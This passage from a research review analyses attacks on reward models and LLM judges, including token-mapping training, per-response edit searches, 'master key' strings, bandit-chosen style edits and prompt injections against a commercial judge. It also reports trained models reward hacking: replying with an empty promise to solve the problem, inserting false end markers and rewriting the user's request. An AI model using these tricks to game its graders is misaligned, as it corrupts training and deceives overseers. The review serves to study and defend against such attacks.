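| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, random shuffle | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 26.3-point gap between the shuffled gibberish and the GPT-5 answers would put the chance that a rater prefers GPT-5 at about four in a trillion. On the Qwen-based target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the random shuffle failed 57 times in 800. Of those failures, 48 came from six prompts on which all eight responses failed.

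The low scores for random tokens rule out the explanation that these reward models overrate anything unfamiliar, as do the scores for the shuffled text before training. That text initially averaged −18.15 against the Llama-based target, even lower than random tokens, and beat GPT-5 in 1.1% of cases. The mapping stayed the same throughout, so the rise to +43.78 came entirely from the feedback.

Zhang and colleagues also truncated the identity-mapping responses at 256-token intervals and scored the results. The shortest versions scored below zero, and none of up to 1,792 tokens reached the GPT-5 average. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the mean score jumped from about +7 to above +30. They conclude that the high score depends on length, but the content of the last 256 tokens may also explain the jump. Scoring the endings alone would help distinguish these explanations. A 1,500-token input limit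 would have blocked these particular texts, though an attacker could have trained with a lower length limit from the start.

Each update uses 64 prompts with eight responses each, which requires 512 scores. One pass over the 10,000 prompts therefore takes about 156 updates and 80,000 scores. Zhang and colleagues give neither the number of passes nor a total, so the number of scores the full attack requires is unknown. The attack does not have to be repeated for each new prompt, because the trained model wrote all 800 test responses without further search.

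TOMPA uses no weights or gradients, but it uses the target's own tokenizer, which a closed service may keep secret. Secrecy might not protect the service much, because the target receives ordinary text and splits it into tokens itself, so an attacker could build the mapping from any public vocabulary. The target would split some of the pieces differently, and Zhang and colleagues did not test how much that would weaken the attack.

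### Editing one response at a time

Tamber and colleagues searched separately for each response instead of training an attacking model. They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected responses, and kept only prompts on which every model they were comparing ranked the chosen response first. The search edits a rejected response until it outscores the chosen one. At each step it starts with 16 versions of the text, makes 16 variants of each, scores all 256 and keeps the best 16, including up to eight from the previous step. It stops after at most 512 steps.

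The variants come from one of three sources. Rudimentary edits insert, delete or swap characters and words at random. Masked-language-model (MLM) swaps use a small language model to propose words that fit the context. HotFlip uses the target's gradients to choose replacement tokens. The first two need only the target's scores, so the experiment compares score-only and gradient attacks on the same reward models, with the same number of scored candidates per step.

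| Target | Rudimentary edits (scores only) | MLM swaps (scores only) | HotFlip (gradients) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamber and colleagues' own 3B model | 93.3% (98 steps) | 99.3% (49) | 95.3% (94) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 86.0% (198) | 95.0% (111) | 86.3% (230) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 57.3% (347) | 89.7% (180) | 68.3% (308) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.0% (215) | 93.7% (118) | 88.0% (166) |

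The figures in brackets are average step counts, with each failure counted as 512 steps. The 8B model in the last row is TOMPA's main target. On all four models, the MLM swaps succeeded more often than HotFlip and in fewer steps, even though the step counts exclude the computation of HotFlip's gradients. A gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a whole token. HotFlip dates from 2018, and a stronger gradient attack might outperform the MLM swaps.

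Part of the MLM swaps' lead may also come from real improvements to the responses. Tamber and colleagues did not check whether the edited response was still worse than the preferred one. In one published example, after 195 swaps, a rejected answer to a harmful request ends with a remark that such content is illegal, which justifies a higher score. This objection applies less to rudimentary edits because they mostly garble the text, and they still succeeded on 84% of responses against the 8B model.

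These rates depend heavily on the size of the search. In a related test on a retrieval model, which ranks passages by their relevance to a query, rudimentary edits succeeded in 99.7% of cases with the full search, but in 72% when the search was limited to a quarter of the candidates per step and at most 128 steps. A model that resists a small search may therefore still fail under a larger one.

Inserting an unrelated sentence, without search, raised the 8B model's score in only 2% of cases. Of the three Skywork models, the 3B was the hardest to attack by search, and the 1B was slightly less susceptible than the 3B to inserted sentences, so neither kind of robustness improved steadily with size.

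### When the gradient attack fails

Tiwari and colleagues attacked process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution, using both gradients and scores. In the gradient attack, they added up to 100 optimised tokens to eight flawed solutions of competition mathematics problems. The mean score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens raised the scores of eight solutions to other problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The attack failed against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, where the mean score fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

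They then trained a small language model on the scores alone. The Qwen model's score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while the share of correct answers fell to zero. The language model had learned to reply to every problem with one sentence promising to solve it step by step.

The reply worked because Tiwari and colleagues took the Qwen model's score for a solution to be the score of its worst step. An attacker who inserts tokens into a flawed solution still has to raise the score of the flawed step, whereas a reply that contains no mathematics contains no mistake. The comparison shows that resistance to a gradient attack is poor evidence of safety against an attacker who sees only scores. It does not show that scores are more useful than gradients, because the two attacks had different budgets and only the second could use any text.

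Training against the Skywork model produced elaborate but wrong solutions. Their scores rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, even though at most 4% of the answers were correct. On new problems, the trained model's solutions averaged 0.64, compared with 0.25 before training. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics, the average dropped to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain came from style. An ordinary test would have missed this sensitivity, because rewording existing solutions had changed the larger 7B version's scores by only 0.02 on average.

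### Flaws that need no search

Some weaknesses are so common that an attacker can exploit them without querying the target first. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and found that biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite earlier work to remove them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes an automatic method for finding such biases. From 50 scored pairs of responses, the method identified six likely weaknesses in RM-Mistral-7B, including a preference for padding, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

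RewardHackBench measures how often ready-made tricks succeed. It comes from *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about repairing reward models, and contains 1,203 pairs of answers. Each pair has a sound answer and a flawed one that follows one of 13 patterns. For the legal and compliance questions, two attorneys prepared the sound answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote them to introduce a flaw, and law students reviewed the results. The flawed versions are on average only 1% longer, so length gives them almost no advantage.

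On the 967 pairs reserved for testing, eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time. Results for particular tricks were much worse than these averages. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the sound answer higher in only 21% of pairs in which the flawed version left out appropriate caveats. Someone who knew of this weakness could exploit it on the first attempt.

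Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B was tested in both this benchmark and the editing experiment. The fixed pairs fooled it 17% of the time, and the search with MLM swaps fooled it 90% of the time. The two tests used different texts, but this makes the gap more striking. Liu and colleagues chose theirs to be deceptive, while Tamber and colleagues started their search from easier cases, pairs that the model ranked correctly.

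Trying every possible text is feasible if the texts are extremely short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. This took about 128,000 or 256,000 scores per model, depending on the size of its vocabulary. One model's highest-scoring answers were reasonable words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", though the top answers varied widely between models. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a gradient method.

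### From a downloaded model to a hosted one

Someone who downloads a model can query it as often as their hardware allows. One pass of TOMPA's training would take 22 hours on a hosted service that accepted one call per second, and the provider could monitor every call.

A provider can also change the scores before returning them, but adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive factor has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. Limiting scores to a fixed range is not enough either, since the Skywork process reward model returns scores between 0 and 1 and training still raised them. Rounding or capping scores could do more, because a group gives the attacking model no training signal if all eight responses to a prompt receive the same returned score. TOMPA's experiments used raw scores and did not test this.

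The experiments also sent the attacking text to the scorer without any filter or review. Anyone who read TOMPA's responses would reject them, and a simple check for meaningful language might catch many. Some of the identity-mapping text would be even easier to catch. One published example repeats the written form of a reserved token, a special entry in the Llama vocabulary that ordinary text does not contain, and a service could strip such strings from its input. The token is the last entry in that vocabulary, so the repetitions probably come from token numbers that were too large for the target and that the mapping reduced to the highest valid one. The random-shuffle example, mostly programming terms and fragments of several languages, is closer to what real customers send, and Adv-RM's unpunctuated answers are closer still.

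These obstacles matter less when the service runs an unmodified open model. An attacker who recognises the model can download it and run the whole search locally, with the tokenizer, raw scores and unlimited queries, so the provider sees only the finished text.

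## Laboratory attacks on language-model judges

Unlike open reward models, many LLM judges run on commercial models with secret weights, so an attacker has to query them. In laboratory experiments, researchers write the judge's prompt themselves or take one from a public benchmark, even when they access the model through an API.

An LLM judge receives its instructions and the text it grades in one prompt, so an attacker can write text that the judge treats as instructions. Scalar reward models offer little opportunity for this attack, which security researchers call prompt injection.

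### Tricks that work without a search

Some early attacks used a single fixed text. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues entered a "null model", which gives the same answer to every question, in AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Fixed answers consisting of self-praise or a demand to win had win rates below 1%. An answer that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt had a length-corrected win rate of 76.8%. GPT-4 mistook the fake instruction and two empty answers in this text for the real ones. The text also exploited GPT-4's tendency to pick the first of two equal answers, so that it could win whether it was shown first or second.

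Zheng and colleagues used random search over a short prefix to raise the win rate to 86.5%, while the best verified real model had 57.5%. The search took 384 steps and tested each change on ten public instructions, which requires at least 3,840 judgments. It used the probability of each verdict, not just the win or loss. They then used the resulting text, without further search, on the benchmark's 805 instructions, none of which had been used in the search.

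Even shorter texts can fool a judge that is given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model in training had started writing only the opening words of a solution, and the judge kept marking them correct. They then tested ten such "master keys", including single punctuation marks and stock introductory phrases, on five sets of questions. They counted an attack as successful if the judge marked a reply containing only the master key as correct.

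| Judge | Average success rate | Highest rate for one key on one dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to reject such replies | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the average rate to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B version. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared the reply with the reference answer, worked better. This cut the 72B model's rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

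These figures describe models from 2024 and 2025, and some newer judges do much better. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of degenerate answer on seven open judges, using 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14. The small specialised judge xVerify accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems, but another specialised judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, accepted a lone bracket on 63%.

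An attacker can also look for new strings. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) has each judge model generate likely beginnings of a solution, up to seven tokens long, and keeps those that change the judge's verdict from "No" to "Yes". The method uses the model's token probabilities, so it suits open models better than hosted ones. The paper tests six general-purpose judges on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string from the collection fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions.

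That standard favors the attacker, because only one string in a collection had to work and a collection could contain hundreds (936 in one case). The median success rate for a single string was 30.3%. The strings also replaced the whole answer. When Li and colleagues instead appended them to a wrong solution, the strings succeeded 58.1% of the time on Omni-Judge, 27.5% on Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges. These rates are more relevant to an attacker who must submit plausible work.

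Complete answers can also exploit a judge's sensitivity to tone and layout. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues added seven kinds of persuasion, including flattery and appeals to pity, to otherwise identical mathematics answers and found that they biased the scores. Attackers don't need a search to use such wording either, but if they can query the judge, they can find out which kinds raise the score.

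### BITE: choosing style edits with a bandit

BITE, which Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) presented in *Turning Bias into Bugs* at the machine-learning conference ICML, automates this process. It has eight edits to choose from:

- give the answer a cheerful tone
- add an invented book citation
- pad the text with redundant sentences
- claim that other people approve of the answer
- weave in an irrelevant detail
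- add Markdown formatting, such as bold type
- rearrange the answer as structured data (JSON)
- add an emoji

The attack starts from one answer and runs for 25 rounds. Each round has five steps:

1. BITE picks an answer at random from a pool of the three best so far.
2. An embedding model turns the question and the answer into a list of numbers, x, and a bandit algorithm uses x to choose an edit.
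3. A small language model, Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B, rewrites the answer accordingly.
4. The judge scores the new version.
5. The bandit records the change in score as the edit's reward. The new version joins the pool, and if the pool now holds more than three answers, the lowest-scoring one leaves.

The bandit algorithm is LinUCB. It chooses the edit b with the highest value of

xᵀθ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x)

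The first part is the gain predicted by a linear model fitted to the edit's earlier rewards, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A_b starts as the identity matrix, and BITE adds xxᵀ to it each time it uses the edit, so the bonus shrinks as BITE tries the edit on similar answers. The constant α scales the bonus.

The formula becomes simpler if x has length 1 and stays the same, which is roughly true when every answer in the pool is a version of the same text. An edit that BITE has used n times, with an average gain of r, then has the value

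nr/(n + 1) + α/√(n + 1)

With α = 1, an edit that gained an average of 0.6 points over three uses has a value of 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95. An untried edit has a value of 1, so BITE would try it next.

Yang and colleagues also prove a regret bound, which compares BITE with an attacker who uses the best edit in every round, as judged by the best linear model. For vectors of d numbers, K edits and T rounds, the regret is at most of order

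dK√T + ζdKT

up to logarithmic factors. The first term grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round eventually approaches zero. The second term covers misspecification, the fact that a real judge's scores do not follow a linear model. Its size depends on ζ, a bound on the root-mean-square error of that model. This term grows in proportion to T, so a loss in every round can remain however long the attack runs.

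The bound guarantees nothing for an attack of 25 rounds. With embeddings of 384 numbers and eight possible edits, the full formula allows about 28 times as much regret as choosing the worst edit every time, even without noise or misspecification. The published algorithm also starts afresh for each question, so it has to fit eight models of 384 numbers each to only 25 rewards. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether BITE chooses edits well.

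Yang and colleagues tested it on questions from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark. The average gains were 2.01 points for Qwen3-235B, 1.91 for DeepSeek-R1, 1.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.36 for o3-mini and 1.35 for Llama-3.3-70B. These averages probably include pairwise comparisons, which they scored on a narrower scale, although they describe all the gains as being on a 9-point scale. Elsewhere in the paper, the gains in 9-point grades alone average 2.2 points on AlpacaEval and 2.4 on Arena-Hard.

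In a regression on the attack data, all five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with italics. Special characters raised scores from Gemini and Qwen but lowered them from o3-mini and DeepSeek.

### What the bandit adds

To measure the bandit's contribution, Yang and colleagues ran the same attack with edits chosen at random. They also tried an attack that only asked for a clearer rewrite in each round. Both versions kept the pool and used the judge's scores to decide which answers stayed in it. The results for their peer-review test were:

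| Judge | Starting score | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

Random edits achieved between 84% and 92% of BITE's gain on four of the judges. On o3-mini they achieved 42%, but BITE's total gain there was only 0.24 points. The chatbot tests gave similar results. In direct comparisons, BITE's final answers scored an average of only 0.105 points higher than those from random edits. Most of the attack's gain therefore comes from the list of edits and from keeping the best results. With eight edits and 25 rounds, random selection already tries each edit about three times.

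Yang and colleagues report an overall success rate above 65%, counting any increase in score as a success. An ordinary revision often meets that standard. On AlpacaEval questions with factual answers, asking once for a clearer rewrite, with no search, raised the grade by at least a point 64.1% of the time. BITE did so 96.0% of the time and random edits 94.8%. Some of the rewritten answers may have been better than the originals.

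Yang and colleagues warn that authors could inflate the scores of their own submissions. In their peer-review test, according to the appendix, the attack edited a model-written review of a paper and left the paper itself unchanged. The test shows that judges can overrate a restyled review, which is weaker evidence about what an author could achieve by restyling a manuscript.

### Lucky scores and changed meanings

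BITE reports the highest score seen during the search, and its appendix doesn't describe scoring the final answer again with the same judge. If the scores were as noisy as in the earlier example (a standard deviation of 0.5), luck alone would add about a point over 25 attempts, which is half of BITE's largest average gain. Random edits benefit from the same luck, so the comparison between the two attacks is still fair, but comparing either one with the starting score is unfair because the starting answer was scored only once.

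Scores that are too high by chance also mislead the bandit, because BITE never rescores the answers in its pool. If an answer got a 9 by luck, a harmless edit to it will usually score lower, and the bandit will record the edit as damaging.

Yang and colleagues used models, not human raters, to check whether the edits preserved meaning. GPT-5 rated the similarity of edited and original answers on a scale from −1 to 1. Padding and JSON scored 1.00, a cheerful tone 0.89 and an invented citation 0.72. An embedding model gave BITE's final answers an average similarity of about 0.91 to the originals.

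Similarity to the original answer is an incomplete test. An invented citation is a false statement, so an answer that contains one deserves a lower score than the original. A claim that other people approve of the answer gives the judge a false reason to raise the score, which is close to prompt injection. These edits do not strictly preserve the answer, but they make a higher score more clearly wrong.

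*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) found that most of the established text attacks it tested inflated LLM reviewers' scores. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) restricted the attack to rewording the abstract. At each of 32 steps, a language model was given its previous paraphrases with their scores and wrote eight new ones. Software discarded any that strayed too far from the original or read unnaturally. The reviewer then scored the whole paper eight times with each remaining abstract in place, and the attack used the average.

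The conference had not accepted the papers, and the LLM reviewers had also scored them low. Under the rules of ICLR, a machine-learning conference that scores papers from 0 to 10, they averaged 4.2 before the attack. Generating as many paraphrases as the full attack, but without feedback from the reviewer, raised the average to 4.6. The full attack raised it to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases.

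Three doctoral students compared 64 of the abstracts with the originals and scored them from 0 (completely different meaning) to 2 (identical meaning). The attack's paraphrases averaged 1.7 to 1.8, about the same as ordinary paraphrases. This is much better evidence than BITE's that the meaning stayed the same.

Averaging eight scores also reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per score, the highest of 256 such averages would still be about 0.5 points too high. But chance cannot explain the whole gain, because the winning paraphrases also raised scores from reviewers not used in the search. With these precautions, the attack needs 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 reviews per paper, about 80 times as many queries as BITE uses per answer.

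### Fixed templates against search

Attackers can also combine prompt injection with search. Two common methods, PAIR and TAP, come from research on getting past chatbots' safety rules. In PAIR, an attacking language model reads its earlier attempts and the target's replies, then writes an improved attempt. TAP develops several lines of attempts at once and drops the less promising ones. When applied to a judge, both methods try to raise the score it gives. Unlike BITE, neither uses a fixed list of edits.

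Yang and colleagues gave PAIR, TAP and BITE 25 interactions each. PAIR raised scores by 0.87 to 1.86 points, depending on the judge, and almost matched BITE on DeepSeek-R1. TAP raised scores by 0.52 to 0.87 points. Four fixed injection templates, each used once, raised scores by 0.65 to 1.29 points, so TAP's more elaborate search did worse than some of the templates.

Part of PAIR's gain may come from changing the meaning of the text it rewrites. In Kaneko's human evaluation, its rewritten abstracts scored only 0.5 to 0.7 out of 2 for preserving the original meaning.

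RobustJudge, an automated framework for testing LLM judges, compared 15 attacks, including fixed templates and searches. One effective attack was a template that combines several injection tricks.

The results also depended on the judge's prompt, so a success rate measured with one prompt may not hold for a judge that uses the same model with a different prompt. RobustJudge's developers also tested the framework on a commercial service from Alibaba.

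Success rates also depend on whether the judge grades one answer or compares two. Pairwise attacks are harder because the answer has to beat a competitor, not just get a higher grade than before. On factual AlpacaEval questions, BITE raised 96.0% of single grades by at least a point but turned only 69.5% of pairwise verdicts in its favour.

An attack can have a higher success rate on one set of questions than on another but a smaller average gain, because the success rate ignores the size of each change. On AlpacaEval, random edits raised the grade by at least a point slightly more often on subjective questions than on factual ones (96.1% against 94.8%), but the average gain on subjective questions was smaller (1.81 points against 2.73). Counting every small rise as a success also makes the rate sensitive to noise. If a judge changes its grade half the time when it regrades the same answer,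 and rises are as common as falls, a quarter of unchanged answers will count as successes.

Two studies can therefore rank templates and searches differently just because they use different metrics. Yang and colleagues mainly compare attacks by average gain. Results also depend on the starting answers. BITE began with competent answers by GPT-4.1-mini, which averaged more than 6 out of 9, so no attack could gain more than about three points on average. A template that distracts the judge from the content has more to gain on a weak or wrong answer, while better formatting may not be enough to rescue one.

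Yang and colleagues also gave each template one attempt and each search 25, so only the searches could benefit from keeping the luckiest score. They tested the injection tricks separately, whereas RobustJudge's template combined them. A fair comparison would use the same starting answers and number of attempts for both kinds of attack, then score the winners again.

Access to gradients gave no clear advantage. Yang and colleagues compared BITE with JudgeDeceiver, a white-box attack from *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), on judges small enough to run locally. JudgeDeceiver gained 1.00 points on Llama-3-8B and 2.00 on Qwen3-8B after 600 steps, while BITE gained 1.48 and 1.91 in 25 rounds. On a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, BITE gained 2.00 points and JudgeDeceiver gained nothing, because JudgeDeceiver optimises the first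 words of the reply.

### Tricks that training discovers

A language model trained with a judge's scores can find an attack that nobody designed. Lyu and colleagues predict which attack it will find by multiplying how often the model produces each one by how often the judge accepts it, a product they call *exposure*. With the 256 responses per training step used in their experiments, an attack that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time produces about 3.1 false rewards per step. One that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of responses produces about 1.2.

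The model exploited at least one trick in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure beforehand. The trick that fooled the judge most often was the first exploited in only six of those runs. An audit of the judge alone can therefore misidentify which weakness a model will exploit first.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training data. Before they did, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses contained any of the tricks, and three control runs without planted tricks led to no exploitation within 300 steps. Those runs used a small model on mathematics problems, and the collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed shows that such tricks can also emerge during training without being planted.

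Training can also produce more elaborate attacks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a language model trained against a judge that reasons before comparing two answers. From the judge's verdicts, the model learned to insert false end-of-text markers and to rewrite the user's request, adding requirements that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1, the judge on a newer version of Arena-Hard, tended to treat these requirements as genuine and favoured the model's answers. Zheng and colleagues had designed a similar trick by hand for their null model, which counterfeited the user's instruction.

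## Tests on commercial scoring services

Researchers who attack a judge they built know its prompt and whether a filter screens its input. Companies that sell scores usually keep both secret, along with the weights. If an attack on such a service fails, an outsider can't tell whether the model resisted it or a filter removed the suspicious text first.

### Alibaba's PAI-Judge

Alibaba Cloud offers two LLM judges, PAI-Judge and PAI-Judge Plus. Both score an answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness, and also give an overall score. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked both services through their public API in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, the paper that introduced RobustJudge.

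The first attacks, five fixed injection templates and the PAIR search, barely changed the scores. The templates did not include the one that combines several tricks, although it was the strongest attack in the laboratory tests.

They then had a small language model repeatedly rewrite a flawed answer, using only the returned scores as feedback and keeping the original errors. This did not reliably raise the scores either. The scores changed greatly only when they added long, repetitive, irrelevant text to the end of the rewritten answer. As the input grew, PAI-Judge's overall score varied between about 4 and 8, and was about 8 at 2,000 characters. PAI-Judge Plus's overall score was more erratic, falling to about 1 at 1,005 and 1,585 characters but reaching about 8 at 2,000.

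These results come from one flawed answer, so they show that such a failure is possible but not how common it is. The study also reports no noise floor for either service, so some of the swings may be ordinary variation between calls. An attacker can still exploit erratic scores by trying many lengths and submitting the version that scores highest, provided it scores high again.

### What is public about Jev

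There is much more evidence on TypeSafe's Jev, although its internals are just as closed. TypeSafe says that Jev has a new architecture and is "neither small nor an LLM". It calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, meaning that Jev's probabilities should match how often its answers are right. *Typed Decision Models* notes that the company has not published the architecture, training data or training reward.

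TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens for Jev and nothing for output, and reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. Jev gives probabilities to two decimal places. TypeSafe has not published the formula for Jev's confidence value, but Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that ranking answers by it gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by the highest probability.

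They also measured how well Jev judges other models' answers. On RewardBench, which tests ordinary preferences, Jev and GPT-6 both chose the better response in 92.5% of pairs, and Jev cost less than 1% as much. Jev did worse on JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out which answer is correct, scoring 78.6% to GPT-6's 93.1%.

### How JevAdvBench attacks Jev

Hu and colleagues sent Jev just over a million search queries to build JevAdvBench. The benchmark has 862 questions from 71 scenarios, including support triage, content moderation and checks on an AI agent's use of tools. 334 questions call for a yes/no probability (Noul), 357 have a list of options (Choice) and 171 use a graded scale (Score). Some come from TypeSafe's documentation, and Hu and colleagues wrote others. They fixed the model version, jev-1.13.0, so that an update could not change the target partway through.

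The benchmark has twelve attack methods, each with its own query budget per question.

| What the attacker does | Query budget | Edits that passed review | Correct decisions flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes characters inside words | 1,024 | 73% | 24.1% |
| Substitutes synonyms | 256 | 69% | 9.1% |
| Paraphrases a sentence | 64 | 93% | 8.0% |
| Adds irrelevant background | 96 | 43% | 67.4% |
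| Adds a third party's opinion | 96 | 67% | 57.5% |
| Adds a flawed argument | 96 | 69% | 77.2% |
| Plants a command to ignore the task | 96 | 69% | 92.0% |
| Plants a false administrator's notice | 96 | 89% | 86.1% |
| Plants a command in a wrong option's description | 96 | 97% | 21.1% |
| Reorders the options | 128 | 100% | 2.4% |
| Reorders the evidence | 128 | 100% | 72.0% |
| Adds wrong options that nearly match the right one | 64 | 19% | 8.3% |

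Seven of the methods share a search loop:

1. DeepSeek Flash, a language model, sees the question, its correct answer and the results of earlier attempts. For six of the methods it also receives a wrong answer to aim for. It proposes 24 edits.
2. The attacker applies each edit separately to the original request and sends the result to Jev once.
3. The search ranks edits that produce a wrong answer first. Within each group, it ranks them by how far Jev's reply has moved from the correct answer.
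4. The search keeps the best edit so far and starts another round. It stops when the answer is wrong by a margin of at least 0.1 or the budget runs out.

For a Choice question, the distance in step 3 is the probability of the leading wrong option minus that of the correct one. Suppose Jev gives the correct option 0.70 and the leading wrong option 0.25. An edit that changes these to 0.55 and 0.40 does not change the decision, but it narrows the gap from 0.45 to 0.15. DeepSeek Flash receives that result in the next round and can propose similar edits. A budget of 96 queries allows four full rounds.

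The other five methods replace this loop with simpler searches, such as trying different orders of the options. Every final edit must then pass the three-call test described earlier.

### Arguments work almost as well as commands

Across all twelve methods, the attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, compared with a noise floor of 0.17%. This average is less informative than the differences between methods because it depends on which methods are included. A benchmark with more paraphrases and fewer planted commands would have produced a lower figure. At least one method succeeded on 91.5% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly.

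Jev rarely changed its answer when the same content appeared in a different form. Reordering the options flipped 2.4% of decisions, and paraphrases and synonyms flipped fewer than 10%. The exception was reordering the evidence, which flipped 72.0%, but that figure comes from only 25 questions and has a 95% interval of 33% to 100%.

Planted commands, a familiar form of prompt injection, flipped up to 92.0%. The 77.2% for flawed arguments is more surprising, since these give a bad reason for a wrong answer without telling the model what to do. On a customer's question about a daily limit, one such argument moved Jev from the correct option, with 1.00 confidence, to "balance", with 0.96 to 0.97.

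Some of the arguments might still have contained commands, so Hu and colleagues checked them with a keyword filter, which matched only 17 of the 536 tested. Without those 17, the success rate was 77.6%. A filter that looks for instructions would therefore miss most of these attacks.

The attacker could also often control which wrong answer Jev gave. On Choice questions, commands to ignore the task produced the attacker's chosen option 92.2% of the time, and flawed arguments 71.0%.

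Many of these edits also worked on open decision models. *FlipJev* (2026) describes a search for short suffixes that affect many inputs. In *VisualJevBench*, Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report success rates of up to 69.6% for edited images on a later version of Jev.

### What the search adds

Hu and colleagues measured the value of searching on a sample of 465 question-method pairs. For each pair, they compared the generator's first proposal with the result of the full search, using the same review and the same three calls for both.

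| Effort | Correct decisions flipped |
| --- | --- |
| One proposal, no search | 13.1% |
| Searches that ended within 24 queries | 29.0% |
| Full search | 43.2% |

If every proposal had an independent 13.1% chance of success, at least one of 24 proposals would succeed about 97% of the time. The actual figure was 29.0%, so some combinations must be far easier to attack than others. More proposals of the same quality mostly fail against the hard combinations.

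A single proposal worked about a quarter of the time for planted commands, but only 0.8% of the time for changes to characters, words or sentences. A developer who tries one example of each attack would therefore miss most of the problem, especially with small edits.

The experiment does not isolate the value of Jev's probabilities. In the first round of the shared loop, feedback can only help choose among 24 proposals that DeepSeek Flash has already written. In later rounds, feedback also guides new proposals, but the loop makes more queries too. A comparison with 96 proposals written without feedback would separate the effect of this guidance from the effect of the extra queries.

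### Did the correct answer stay the same?

The success rate of near-miss options fell from 38.4% to 8.3% once the review had removed those that restated the right answer. The review also lowered the rate for synonyms from 27.5% to 9.1% and the rate for character changes from 41.2% to 24.1%. The rate for planted commands fell only from 93.1% to 92.0%. Without any review, the overall rate would have been 55.1%.

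The review kept 5,586 edits. The first stage took three votes from DeepSeek Flash on whether each edit preserved the answer. Edits that had fooled at least one decision model then went through a stricter test, which could remove an edit only if GPT-6.1 confirmed the rejection. Reordered options and evidence did not need these checks, because reordering doesn't change the content.

This procedure can bias the success rate in both directions. Requiring two models to agree before removing an edit leaves doubtful successes in the count, which raises the rate. Invalid edits that fooled no model never reach the stricter test, so they stay in the count as failures and lower the rate. DeepSeek Flash also wrote most of the edits it later reviewed, and the earlier comparison with Claude's labels showed only weak to moderate agreement.

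If a quarter of the counted successes were invalid, removing them would lower the overall rate from 46.3% to about 39%. Hu and colleagues also give a stricter figure of 32.3%, which counts every edit that the review removed as a failed attack. Both rates are still far above the noise floor. The gap between 2.4% for option order and 92.0% for commands is also too large for reviewer error to explain, but the gap between synonyms and near-miss options means little.

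The reference answers are a smaller concern. Most of them are Jev's own stable answers, so its 92.9% accuracy before the attacks partly reflects agreement with itself. If a reference is wrong, an edit that corrects Jev could also be counted as a successful attack. The three language-model agents that checked the references disputed only seven of the original 591, and Hu and colleagues corrected five of those. Wrong references are probably rare, unless Jev and the three agents make the same mistakes.

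### Wrong answers above the threshold

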